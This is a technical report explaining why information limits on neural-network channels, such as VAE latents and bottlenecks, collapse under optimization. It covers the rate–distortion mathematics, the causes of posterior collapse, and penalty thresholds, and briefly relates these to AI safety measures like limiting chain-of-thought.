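# Why information limits on neural network channels collapse under optimization, and what this means for AI safety

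## What does it mean to limit the information a channel carries?

An information limit restricts how much one part of a neural network can pass to another. The information travels through a channel, which can be any intermediate quantity, such as a vector of numbers, a whole layer, or text that a language model writes before it answers. The part of the network that writes to the channel is the encoder, and the part that reads it to produce the output is the decoder. Engineers use information limits to compress data and to make a network discard irrelevant detail. Safety researchers also use them because people can inspect a small, simple channel more easily than a whole network. The limits are hard to get right because training, which adjusts a network step by step to lower a numerical score called the loss, often leaves the channel empty, lets it carry everything available, or moves the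 information to another route.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) give a clear example of the empty channel in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*. They trained networks to copy small pictures of handwritten digits through a channel of 64 numbers, and added a penalty to the loss for each unit of information sent. With a penalty of 1.10 per unit, the trained channel carried 0.0004 units, which is effectively nothing. When the input was an 8, the output was a 3. The 3 was well drawn because the decoder had learned to draw plausible digits without information from the channel. With a penalty of 0.1, the same architecture sent 156 units and returned nearly pixel-perfect copies. A designer who sets the higher penalty presumably wants a short summary of the picture, such as "an 8 with thick strokes", but gets none. Researchers call this outcome posterior collapse. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous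 Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had already seen it in most of their attempts to train a similar model on text.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory help explain what the designer is penalizing. The first is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), which measures how uncertain a variable X is. Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

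Mutual information, I(X;Z), is the amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. Suppose the input X is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1, and the channel Z is a single symbol that matches X nine times in ten. Without Z, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit. Knowing Z reduces it to 0.47 bits, so the channel carries 0.53 bits about the input.

The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It is zero only when the two are equal. It can be read as the average number of extra bits needed to describe a draw from p with a code designed for q. In the coin example, when the input is 1, the encoder sends a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1. Against a reference that gives each symbol probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The other input gives the same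 divergence.

The average divergence equals the mutual information here because the 50/50 reference is the encoder's average output over all inputs. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) states the general rule that the average divergence equals the mutual information when the reference is the encoder's own average output, and is larger for any other reference.

### The variational autoencoder

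The digit-copying model is a variational autoencoder, a design that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It works as follows.

1. The encoder takes an input x, such as a picture, and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the channel.
2. The model draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve and sets z = μ + σε. The resulting vector z is the latent code, and it is all that passes through the channel.
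3. The decoder takes z and outputs a probability distribution over possible inputs. Training rewards it for giving high probability to the x that actually went in.
4. A reference distribution over codes, the prior, stays the same for every input. It is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension.

The noise in step 2 makes the limit effective. Bowman and colleagues explain that without a penalty, training would shrink σ almost to zero, and each input would get its own near-exact point in the space of codes. The penalty counteracts this with the KL divergence between the encoder's bell curve and the prior, which in one dimension is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1) nats. An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 matches the prior, so the penalty is zero. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, a fairly definite signal, the penalty is about 2.3 nats.

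The full loss has two terms:

loss = distortion + β × rate

Distortion is the average of −log d(x|z), where d(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the true input. It measures, in nats, how much more information someone who has read the code would need to identify the exact input. Rate is the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior. The penalty weight β is the amount each nat of rate adds to the loss. With β = 1, the loss is the negative of the evidence lower bound, the standard training objective for these models. This bound never exceeds the "evidence", which is the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the data.

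The name "posterior collapse" comes from the same theory, in which the encoder's distribution approximates the posterior, the distribution over codes that could have produced a given input. In a collapse, the encoder's distribution no longer depends on the input, and in a variational autoencoder it equals the prior.

### What the rate measures

It is tempting to treat the rate as the amount of information in the channel, but the two are not the same. Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, showed that the rate splits exactly into two parts:

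rate = I(X;Z) + KL(average code ‖ prior)

The average code is the distribution of z over all inputs. The ratio of the encoder's distribution to the prior equals the ratio of the encoder's distribution to the average code, times the ratio of the average code to the prior. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and averaging over inputs then gives the rate as the information plus the mismatch between the average code and the prior. Because the mismatch cannot be negative, the rate is an upper bound on the information.

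If the reference in the coin example instead assigns 0 a probability of 0.8, the information is still 0.53 bits because the encoder hasn't changed. The average divergence rises to 0.85 bits, and the extra 0.32 bits are mismatch.

So an encoder can lower the rate in two ways. It can rearrange its codes so that, taken together, they fit the prior better, which loses no information, or it can make the codes for different inputs harder to tell apart, which destroys information. In the coin example, an encoder that ignores the input and sends a 0 four times in five brings the rate to zero, removing both the 0.53 bits of information about the input and the mismatch with the prior. A one-nat reduction lowers the penalty by the same amount either way, and *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) gives this as the reason that collapse occurs as an unintended consequence.

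The mismatch can be large in practice. Hoffman and Johnson trained variational autoencoders on the same kind of handwritten digits and measured both parts, in nats:

| Channel dimensions | Rate | Mutual information | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.41 | 7.20 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 19.17 | 10.82 | 8.35 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 10.67 | 9.53 |

Going from 10 to 20 dimensions raised the rate by a nat but added no measured information. This comparison needs some care, because Hoffman and Johnson measured how well a code identifies one of 60,000 training images. That quantity cannot exceed log 60,000, or about 11 nats, and both larger models were already close to the limit. Even so, nearly half of the penalized rate in those models was not information about the image.

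### The information bottleneck

A variational autoencoder tries to reproduce its input. Often a designer wants something else from the channel: enough to predict some target Y, and little besides. Tishby and colleagues use speech as an illustration. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so if the words are what matters, one can throw away most of the signal and lose nothing relevant. Their method, the information bottleneck, looks for a representation Z that solves

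maximize I(Z;Y) − β × I(Z;X)

The first term is the information the channel carries about the target, and the second is the information it carries about the input. In this report, β always multiplies the input term, so a large β means a tight limit. The 1999 formulation attaches β to the target term instead, so a large β there means little compression.

Mutual information is hard to compute for large networks. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) therefore replaced both terms with bounds that a network can be trained on. The result is the familiar loss of distortion + β × rate, where distortion is now the error in predicting Y. The variational autoencoder is the special case in which the target is the input itself and β is 1. On digit classification, the method cut the error rate from 1.38% to 1.13% with the same basic network. The best results came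 at rates on the order of 10 to 100 bits, well above the 3.3 bits that are enough to identify one of ten digits.

The bottleneck objective assumes that the decoder learns about the input only through Z, but many real systems violate this assumption. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) points out that a language model writing its final answer can attend to the original question as well as to its own reasoning. This is a bypass, a route that gives the decoder information the limited channel was meant to carry. A penalty on the reasoning text does not limit the information the model gets directly from the question.

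### Prices, set rates and physical restrictions

Designers have several ways to impose a limit, and they behave differently under training.

One way to limit a channel is to add a penalty to the loss for each nat it carries. The designer sets the size of the penalty, as with β above, and training determines how many nats the channel carries. Some familiar penalties are equivalent to this. Massoli and colleagues prove that penalizing the length of a model's reasoning is the same as penalizing its rate under a reference in which every token (a word or piece of a word) is equally likely. A text of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V then counts as T × log V nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token adds 10.8 nats, whether it is a crucial step or filler.

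The designer can instead set the rate itself, as a floor, a target or a cap. Alemi and colleagues start from a cap when they derive their bottleneck, maximizing the information about the prediction target while keeping I(X;Z) below a constant. To set a target rate, the designer can penalize the distance between the measured rate and the desired one. Capping the rate is often treated as equivalent to adding a weighted penalty on it, but *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that in common classification tasks, no choice of weight recovers the solutions that different caps would give. Because the rate is an upper bound on the information, capping the rate also caps the information, but a floor on the rate doesn't guarantee that the channel carries any. For example, an encoder that outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 for every input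 has a rate of 2.3 nats but gives the decoder no information about the input.

A physical restriction changes the channel rather than the loss. The designer can reduce the number of dimensions, add noise, allow only discrete symbols, or cap the number of tokens. For example, 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 1,560 bits. Reducing the number of dimensions limits information less than it appears to, because a single real number without noise can in principle hold unlimited information in its digits. How much noise limits the information depends on the strength of the signal. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance), a signal with three times the variance of the noise carries 1 bit. If the encoder can make its outputs larger, it can send more information through the same noise.

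### The two trivial extremes

Whichever limit the designer picks, two solutions satisfy the mathematics without giving a useful channel. At the zero-rate extreme, the encoder's output has the same distribution for every input, so the decoder produces its output without any information about the input. The 8 that came back as a 3 is an example. At the full-copy extreme, the channel carries everything available, as when the code is the input in another form. Prediction tasks allow a second version of this extreme, which Kolchinsky and colleagues analyze, where the encoder computes the answer and the channel holds a copy of it. The decoder has nothing left to do, and someone who inspects the channel learns the answer but not how the network reached it.

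Useful solutions exist between the extremes. In the digit experiments, a run in which β started lower and was raised to 1.0 settled at a rate of 6.2 nats. Its copies kept the digit's identity and stroke width but varied in the details, which is roughly what one would want from a summary. But the standard objective, distortion plus rate, was almost the same for this model (80.3 nats) as for the one with the empty channel (80.6 nats).

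Demisse found a similar result with color photographs and a decoder that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. In a standard variational autoencoder, 378 of 512 channel dimensions had collapsed. A modified version that kept all 512 in use scored 3.494 bits per dimension of the image, against 3.518 for the standard one. A developer who looked only at the score would have little reason to suspect that most of the channel was unused.

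### Safety measures that take this form

Several AI safety proposals limit the information a channel carries, even when their designers describe them in other terms. Developers shorten or restrict a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, which overseers read to predict what the model will do. Latent reasoning replaces that text with continuous vectors, whose size and noise limit how much information they can hold. Concept layers force a prediction through a small set of units that stand for concepts people can name. Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, can rely on irrelevant features such as style, and *InfoRM* (2024) adds an information bottleneck inside the reward model to filter them out. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla examine how such a bottleneck affects the internal representations of reward models trained for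 safety, which they say was previously unclear.

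## Why does a penalized channel stop being used?

Researchers explain posterior collapse in two ways. Some attribute it to training, which fails to reach a solution that uses the channel even though that solution has a lower loss. Others attribute it to the loss itself, which can be lowest when the channel carries no information. A designer needs to know which explanation applies, because better training helps only in the first case.

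### A text model that did not use its code

Bowman and colleagues gave the first detailed account of the problem. In their variational autoencoder for text, the encoder turns a sentence into a code, and the decoder writes the sentence back one word at a time. During training, the decoder predicts each word from the code and the correct previous words. This decoder is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each piece of its output from the earlier pieces, so it is a complete language model even without the code. Bowman and colleagues hoped that the code would hold the topic, style and overall syntax of a sentence, and leave the details of wording to the decoder.

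Plain training gave a rate of zero and the same performance as an ordinary language model. To get any use out of the code, they raised the penalty weight gradually from zero and hid some of the previous words from the decoder at random. They then tested the model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and kept only settings in which the code carried a non-trivial amount. They also tried a decoder that received no previous words at all. The average test losses per sentence, in nats, were:

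| Decoder | Language model without a code | Autoencoder, total loss | Rate within that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

At a penalty weight of 1, a code lowers the loss only if it removes more distortion than it adds in rate. With the previous words available, the code added 2 nats of rate but reduced distortion by only 1 nat, from 100 to 99, so the loss rose from 100 to 101 nats. Without the previous words, it added 15 nats of rate and reduced distortion by 25 nats, from 135 to 110, so the loss fell by 10 nats. Most of the information the code could provide was apparently already predictable from the previous words.

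We can't tell from these test figures whether an empty channel was the best solution available. The autoencoder's figure is an upper bound on its true loss, while the language model's is exact. The autoencoder also did better on the training sentences, with 98 nats to the language model's 100.

### How training can empty the channel

Bowman and colleagues blamed the early stages of training. The encoder starts with random weights, so the code at first is mostly noise. Their decoder was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and small disturbances to its internal state affect its predictions a good deal. It therefore learns to discount the code and predict from the previous words, which is easier. After that, almost no gradient passes between decoder and encoder. (The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it sets the direction of each training step.)

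A toy model shows why the gradient fades. Suppose the encoder sends z = vx + noise, and the decoder outputs wz as its guess at x. Increasing w helps only if the code contains some signal, so the useful part of the gradient on w is proportional to v. Likewise, the useful part of the gradient on v is proportional to w, because increasing v helps only if the decoder responds to the code. Both gradients are zero when both weights are zero. Near that point, the useful gradients are weak, while the noise pushes w toward zero and the penalty pushes v toward zero.

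He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced the process in more detail. They started from another way of writing the standard loss:

loss = −log p(x) + KL(encoder's distribution ‖ true posterior)

Here p(x) is the probability that the whole model assigns to the input. The true posterior, which the encoder's distribution approximates, depends on the current decoder. Training can shrink the second term by moving the encoder's distribution toward the true posterior, or by changing the decoder so that the true posterior moves toward the encoder's distribution. Early in training, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for every input, and a decoder that stops depending on the code produces a true posterior that matches it.

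To watch this happen, He and colleagues trained a model with a one-number code on artificial sequences. For 500 examples, they plotted the average code under the encoder against the average code under the true posterior. Both averages began at zero for every example. The true posterior's averages then spread out, while the encoder's stayed near zero. The spread means that the decoder had begun to associate different codes with different sequences. Later the true posterior's averages fell back to zero, and the model had collapsed.

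Their remedy leaves the loss unchanged. Before each update to the decoder, they update the encoder repeatedly until it stops improving. They return to ordinary training once the mutual information between input and code stops rising, usually within five passes over the data. Ordinary training gave a rate of 0.0 nats on text from both Yahoo and Yelp, while the new procedure gave 5.6 on Yahoo and 3.4 on Yelp. The code stayed in use after ordinary training resumed. Raising the encoder's learning rate instead did not work. At two, four or six times the decoder's learning rate, the Yelp model still collapsed, and at eight times or more the rate grew uncontrollably.

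The encoder may also contribute to collapse. Long, Cao and Cheung (2019), in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, point out that text encoders usually compute the code from their state after the last word, which tends to reflect mostly the later words. Different sentences then produce similar features and codes that are hard to tell apart. When they took the maximum of each feature over all the words, the rate on the Yahoo texts rose from 0.0 to 3.7 nats and the estimated loss fell from 328.6 to 327.2 nats. The decoder was unchanged, so its strength alone can't explain the original model's collapse.

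Demisse turns the fading gradient into a ratio. In a collapsed dimension, the encoder's standard deviation σ is 1. At a penalty weight of 1, the penalty pushes σ toward 1 with a force of 1/σ − σ. The reconstruction gradient, which comes from the distortion term, pushes the other way. Demisse divides the size of the reconstruction gradient by the size of the penalty's force:

ρ = |reconstruction gradient| / |1/σ − σ|

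Both forces shrink as σ approaches 1, so the outcome depends on which shrinks faster. The penalty's force is roughly 2(1 − σ), proportional to the distance from 1. Suppose the reconstruction gradient falls with the square of that distance, as 2(1 − σ)². At σ = 0.9 it is 0.02 against a penalty force of 0.21, and at σ = 0.99 it is 0.0002 against 0.02. The reconstruction gradient has dropped from about a tenth of the penalty force to a hundredth, and the dimension keeps moving toward collapse. The larger σ also makes the code noisier, which in turn weakens the reconstruction gradient further.

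In a test on artificial data with two clusters, the reconstruction gradient for the weaker dimension reached zero before σ reached 1, as the argument predicts. But the argument assumes the gradient's decay rate rather than deriving it from the decoder's structure. Its theoretical threshold is also far from the measured one. In theory a dimension is at risk when ρ falls below 1, but on a set of small color photographs, the threshold that best separated active from collapsed dimensions was about 0.006. The ratio ρ looks more useful for diagnosing collapse in a trained model than for predicting it.

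### Why an empty channel can have the lowest loss

In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016), Chen, Kingma and colleagues argue that collapse would often occur even if training worked perfectly. Their argument treats the autoencoder as a way of sending data in as few nats as possible. It uses a scheme known as bits-back coding:

1. The sender takes an input x, draws a code z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x), and transmits z with a scheme designed for the prior p(z). This takes −log p(z) nats.
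2. The sender then transmits whatever the receiver needs to get from the decoder's prediction to the exact input. This takes −log d(x|z) nats.
3. Part of this length comes back. Many codes would have served for the same input, so the sender can let a second message decide which one to send. If four codes were equally suitable, the choice among them could carry 2 bits. The receiver, having recovered x, runs the same encoder and reads the second message from the choice. On average this recovers −log q(z|x) nats.
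4. The net length is therefore log q(z|x) − log p(z) − log d(x|z). Averaged over codes and inputs, this is exactly the standard loss, rate plus distortion.
5. The same quantity equals −log p(x) plus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. No model can get the average of −log p(x) below the entropy of the data, so the loss is at least the entropy plus the average divergence.

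The divergence in step 5 is extra loss that comes from using the code. Most encoders can only output a simple bell curve, and the true posterior rarely has that shape when the decoder uses the code. A decoder that can model the data perfectly on its own can avoid this loss by ignoring the code. Every code is then equally compatible with every input, so the true posterior is the prior, and the encoder can match it exactly by always outputting the prior. The divergence is then zero and the loss equals the entropy of the data, which is the lowest loss any solution can reach. A solution that uses the code can reach the same loss only if its encoder matches the true posterior exactly, and any mismatch makes its loss higher.

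Real decoders are imperfect, so using the code can sometimes reduce the loss. Lucas and Verbeek (2017), in *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders*, state that leaving the code empty is better if the decoder's loss without it is lower than the entropy of the data plus the mismatch. For example, if the data have an entropy of 100 nats and any use of the code brings a mismatch of 2, solutions that use the code have a loss of at least 102. A decoder that reaches 101 without the code is better off leaving it empty, but if it reaches only 105, the code could help.

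This fits the Penn Treebank results, where the decoder without previous words could capture how words depend on one another only through the code. Melis, György and Blunsom (2020), in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse*, prove a more general result. If a decoder treats parts of the data as independent once the code is known, but those parts depend on one another, a collapsed model cannot match the data perfectly. An autoregressive decoder does not assume this independence, so in principle it can always match the data perfectly with an empty channel. They add that this explains why collapse is less common in image models that use the code to predict each pixel independently.

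### Collapse without an approximate encoder

The bits-back argument depends on a mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior, and He and colleagues' account depends on the encoder falling behind. But Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, show that collapse can happen even with a perfect encoder. They prove that the true posterior equals the prior if and only if the code is non-identifiable, meaning that the model gives the observed data the same probability whatever the code is.

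The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data given the code. The posterior therefore equals the prior if and only if that probability is the same for every code.

Their main example has 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters. The model has a two-valued code, intended to identify a point's cluster, and a very flexible decoder. In one solution, each code value produces one cluster. In another, both values produce the full mixture, so the code carries no information about the point. Both solutions assign exactly the same probability to the data, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one where the code works as intended.

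Wang and colleagues conclude that collapse comes mainly from the model and the data, not from optimization. The theorem alone supports a weaker claim, because it holds at any setting of the weights, including one where training got stuck at a poor loss. It describes a collapsed model without showing how the model collapsed. The cluster example is better evidence for their conclusion, because the collapsed solution in that example is one of the best possible.

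Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) reach a related result in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, using a very weak decoder whose output is a linear function of the code plus random noise. If the designer fixes the noise at a high level, the model can account for variation in the data as noise, and solutions with unused code dimensions become stable. This happens even when training maximizes the exact probability of the data, with no encoder and no KL penalty. Adding the encoder and the penalty creates no additional local optima. If the model learns the noise level, these solutions stop being stable, because lowering the noise while using more of the code improves the fit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) likewise find, in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, that collapse begins at a threshold that depends on the data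 and the model's settings.

So neither a strong decoder nor a poor encoder is necessary for collapse. The KL penalty isn't always the cause either, although it is the obvious candidate.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The most direct test is to find a solution that uses the code and compare its loss with that of a collapsed solution. A lower loss means that ordinary training missed a better solution, while a higher loss means that the collapsed solution is better by the designer's own measure.

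He et al. report the numbers for this comparison. The table gives the full loss in nats, with the rate in brackets. The last dataset, OMNIGLOT, contains handwritten characters. The first column of results is for autoregressive models with no code, whose loss a collapsed autoencoder could in principle match.

| Dataset | Model without a code | Ordinary training | Extra encoder updates |
|---|---|---|---|
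| Yahoo | 328.0 | 329.1 (0.0) | 329.8 (5.6) |
| Yelp | 358.1 | 358.5 (0.0) | 357.9 (3.4) |
| OMNIGLOT | 89.73 | 89.67 (1.5) | 89.52 (2.5) |

On Yelp and OMNIGLOT, the extra updates found solutions that carried more information and had a lower loss than those from ordinary training. On Yahoo, the solution with the code had a higher loss than both alternatives, so a designer selecting models by loss would have chosen an empty channel. The differences in loss are small. On Yahoo they are less than 2 nats out of about 330, and on Yelp the advantage over the model without a code is smaller than the variation between that model's own runs.

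The Yahoo result also shows the mismatch from the bits-back argument. He and colleagues estimated −log p(x), which is the loss without the mismatch, by drawing 500 codes for each input. Using the code lowered this estimate from 329.0 to 328.2 nats. But the gap between the full loss and the estimate, which roughly measures the mismatch, grew from 0.1 to 1.6 nats. The model therefore gained 0.8 nats in fit but lost 1.5 to mismatch. On Yelp it gained 1.4 and lost only 0.8, so using the code lowered the full loss.

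If mismatch was the problem on Yahoo, a more accurate encoder should make the code worthwhile. He et al. ran a much slower method that refines the encoder's output separately for each text, while gradually raising the penalty weight. The gap was only 0.6 nats, and the loss was 327.8 with a rate of 5.2. That loss is slightly below the 328.0 of the model without a code, but the difference is again within the variation between runs.

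### Bad stationary points in deep networks

*The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) argues that researchers use "posterior collapse" for several different problems. Some collapse is harmless, as when a model has more dimensions than it needs and leaves the spare ones empty. Collapse can also be the true optimum of a badly chosen loss, such as one with too large a penalty weight. A strong autoregressive decoder can make an empty channel optimal too, and the model then still assigns high probability to the data. Finally, training can get stuck in a poor solution where the channel is empty and the model fits the data badly. A good likelihood score therefore points to a strong decoder, while a bad score suggests either a poorly chosen loss or a training failure.

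They prove that such traps exist even in very simple models. With a linear decoder and a learned noise level, every local minimum is also a global one, but if an arbitrarily small nonlinearity is added, this fails for some datasets. Their proof uses two data points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a one-dimensional code. One solution reproduces both points perfectly, but there is also a local minimum where the channel carries no information and the decoder outputs the average, (0, 0), for both.

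To see whether this matters in practice, Dai and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL penalty, with 1 to 10 hidden layers on small pictures of clothing. The training error fell at first and then rose as the networks got deeper. A deep network can represent everything a shallower one can, so a higher training error means training got stuck. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks and in networks with skip connections, which carry signals past some layers and usually make deep networks easier to train.

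The paper then connects this failure to collapse. A variational autoencoder of the same depth has at least as much reconstruction error, because it adds noise and a penalty. If it learns its output noise level, the best value is the average squared error, so a large error leads to a high noise level. Dividing squared errors by this noise level in the loss makes them count for less relative to the rate. Dai and colleagues prove that above some finite noise level, an empty channel has a lower loss than continuing to use the code with the current decoder. Training that got stuck for reasons unrelated to the penalty can therefore end in a collapse that the penalty seems to have caused. Starting with a low penalty weight may not help, because the reconstruction error is already too high.

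The evidence for the last link is weaker than for the others. In models of face photographs, more dimensions had σ close to 1 as depth increased, which fits the account but does not isolate the cause. The depth experiments show that training can fail without any limit on information, so a designer who sees an empty channel in a deep model should check for this kind of failure before changing the penalty.

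### Both explanations can hold at once

Melis and colleagues describe how the causes interact. An imperfect encoder makes the code look less useful than it is, because the loss includes the mismatch. Random sampling of the code adds noise to the gradients, which makes the encoder harder to improve. The loss may also be the same whether or not a solution uses the code. Collapse removes both the mismatch and the sampling noise, so a collapsed model can look well trained by either measure.

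Chen et al. don't deny the training problems either. They say their argument applies when training can optimize the loss well, and they still use techniques that make training easier. He et al. show only that better solutions sometimes exist for particular decoders. Those decoders were not strong enough to model the data perfectly, so the results are compatible with the bits-back argument. As decoders improve, the objective should explain more of the collapse and training problems less, unless encoders improve too.

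When the empty channel has the lowest loss, I think it is misleading to describe collapse as training "escaping" the designer's limit, because training did what the loss specified. The designer wanted a useful summary of the input, but the loss contained no term for usefulness. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they call the objective "often completely disconnected" from learning a good representation. "Escape" fits even less well when training stalls at a higher loss than it could have reached, since the result is then poor by the designer's loss too.

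The distinction also affects the remedy. If training stalls, the designer can keep the loss and change the procedure, as He and colleagues did. If the loss itself favors an empty channel, the designer has to change the model or the loss, as Lucas and Verbeek did by adding a second decoder. This decoder must reconstruct the image, or a coarser version of it, from the code without seeing any previous pixels, so the code has to carry information about the image. The autoregressive decoder, however strong, can then use that information to lower its own loss.

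## How strong must the penalty be before information disappears?

For most networks, no formula gives how high the penalty weight must be before an empty channel becomes the best solution. But *Posterior Collapse as Automatic Spectral Pruning* (Hirn, 2026) derives that weight exactly for a linear variational autoencoder, in which the code is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise and the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the code.

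### The threshold for one direction

Take the toy model from the previous section again, with an encoder that sends z = ax + noise and a decoder that guesses wz. The input x varies around zero with variance λ, and the noise has variance s². The decoder models its own error as a bell curve with a fixed variance σ², called the decoder noise, so the distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, the loss is

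loss = [(1 − wa)²λ + w²s²] / 2σ² + (β/2)(a²λ + s² − ln s² − 1)

The first term is the distortion and the second is β times the rate. Hirn minimizes this over a, s and w as follows.

1. **Eliminate the decoder.** For any given encoder, the best w is aλ/(a²λ + s²). With that choice the average squared error is λ(1 − m), where m = a²λ/(a²λ + s²). This m is the signal fraction, the share of the code's variance that comes from the input. It is 0 for an empty channel and approaches 1 as the noise vanishes.
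2. **Choose the scale of the code.** Multiplying the signal and the noise by the same number changes neither m nor the error. The encoder can therefore use whatever scale has the lowest rate, which is a total variance of 1, the same as the prior's. The rate is then −½ ln(1 − m).
3. **Minimize over the signal fraction.** The loss is now λ(1 − m)/2σ² − (β/2) ln(1 − m). Near m = 0, a small increase in m lowers the distortion by λ/2σ² per unit and raises the penalty by β/2 per unit. The penalty gets steeper as m grows, so if the first small increase doesn't pay, no larger one does. If it does pay, the two slopes balance at 1 − m = βσ²/λ.
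4. **Read off the threshold.** When βσ² ≥ λ, the best signal fraction is zero and the direction drops out. Otherwise the channel carries ½ ln(λ/βσ²) nats about it.

### Several directions collapse one at a time

Real data have many variables, which are usually correlated. Principal components describe the same data using uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. In a linear model with enough channel dimensions, the loss splits into a separate problem for each direction, each with its own threshold.

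Suppose three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, and the decoder noise σ² is 1. The formula gives these rates in nats:

| Penalty weight β | Variance 4 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.25 | Total rate | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 3.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |

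Every direction that stays in the channel has the same squared error, βσ². The channel carries no information about directions whose variance is below that level.

As the penalty grows, it first removes the direction that helps reconstruction least, however important that direction is to the designer. In photographs of road junctions, for example, the color of a traffic light affects only a few pixels, so it accounts for very little of the variance. The penalty would remove information about that color long before information about the brightness of the sky.

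The order also depends on units. If someone recorded the third variable in units one-fifth the size, its values would be five times larger and its variance would be 6.25, so it would be the last to disappear instead of the first. For the same reason, a value such as β = 1 means little by itself. Hirn suggests dividing βσ² by the total variance of the data, which makes the number comparable across datasets. At 0.01, the channel keeps only directions that account for more than 1% of the total variance.

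Hirn tested the theory on 19 climate variables measured at about 800,000 places around the world. He trained a linear model at many penalty weights, recorded the weight at which each direction collapsed, and separately measured how much each direction reduced the reconstruction error. The two nearly matched, as predicted, except for the weakest directions, where the threshold estimates became inaccurate. Because the model was linear, the match mostly confirms that training finds the solution the algebra describes.

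In *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, Wang and Ziyin (2022) tried the same kind of prediction on nonlinear networks, using handwritten digits and a five-dimensional channel. The linear theory predicted collapses at penalty weights of 2.57, 2.84, 3.25, 3.74 and 5.12. At a weight of 1, the model generated sharp and varied digits. The digits became blurrier and more alike as the weight passed each threshold, and at a weight of 6 the model produced the same image every time.

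### The rate reaches zero gradually

In the formula, the rate falls continuously to zero as the weight β rises to the threshold. In the example, the direction with variance 4 carries 0.14 nats at a weight of 3, 0.01 nats at 3.9 and nothing at 4. The slope does change abruptly, from a fall of 0.125 nats per unit of β just below the threshold to zero above it. So a designer who raises the weight in small steps should see the rate shrink before it vanishes, at least in the linear case.

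Li and colleagues call collapse a phase transition, by analogy with abrupt changes in matter. They derive the same threshold without assuming linear networks. The collapsed solution becomes stable when βσ² exceeds the largest variance of the data along any direction. They then test this threshold on three datasets.

- **Synthetic data.** They drew eight-dimensional data whose largest variance was 1, and varied the decoder noise with β fixed at 1. The rate reached zero at a noise level of about 1, as predicted.
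- **CIFAR-10.** This is a standard set of small color photographs, which they reduced to 8 × 8 gray pixels. The predicted noise level was 23.78.
- **Fashion-MNIST.** For these pictures of clothing they used convolutional networks, fixed the noise at 1 and varied the weight instead. The predicted weight was 22.15.

The rate approached zero near the predicted value on both image datasets too. The curves they fitted to the measured rates all pass within 0.05 nats of zero at the threshold, so the discontinuity is in the slope, not in the KL divergence itself as their abstract describes. The synthetic results also agree with the linear formula far below the threshold. At a noise level of 0.5, the formula gives 1.09 nats for their four-dimensional channel, and their fitted curve gives 1.11.

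Hirn uses the same mathematics to study stability but is more cautious about the physics. He does not claim a true phase transition, because a variational autoencoder minimizes a loss over its weights instead of averaging over microscopic states as a physical system does.

### A stable collapse may not be the best solution

Li and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, any small change to the encoder and decoder around the collapsed solution makes the loss worse. Only the simplest parts of those changes affect the result, which is why nonlinear networks have the same threshold as linear ones. But the proof does not compare the collapsed solution with distant ones, and they leave the analysis of other solutions to future work.

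Wang and Ziyin prove that in their linear model an empty channel is locally stable only if it is also the global minimum, the solution with the lowest loss. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) finds a matching result for training, where every resting point other than the empty channel becomes unstable once the penalty exceeds the threshold.

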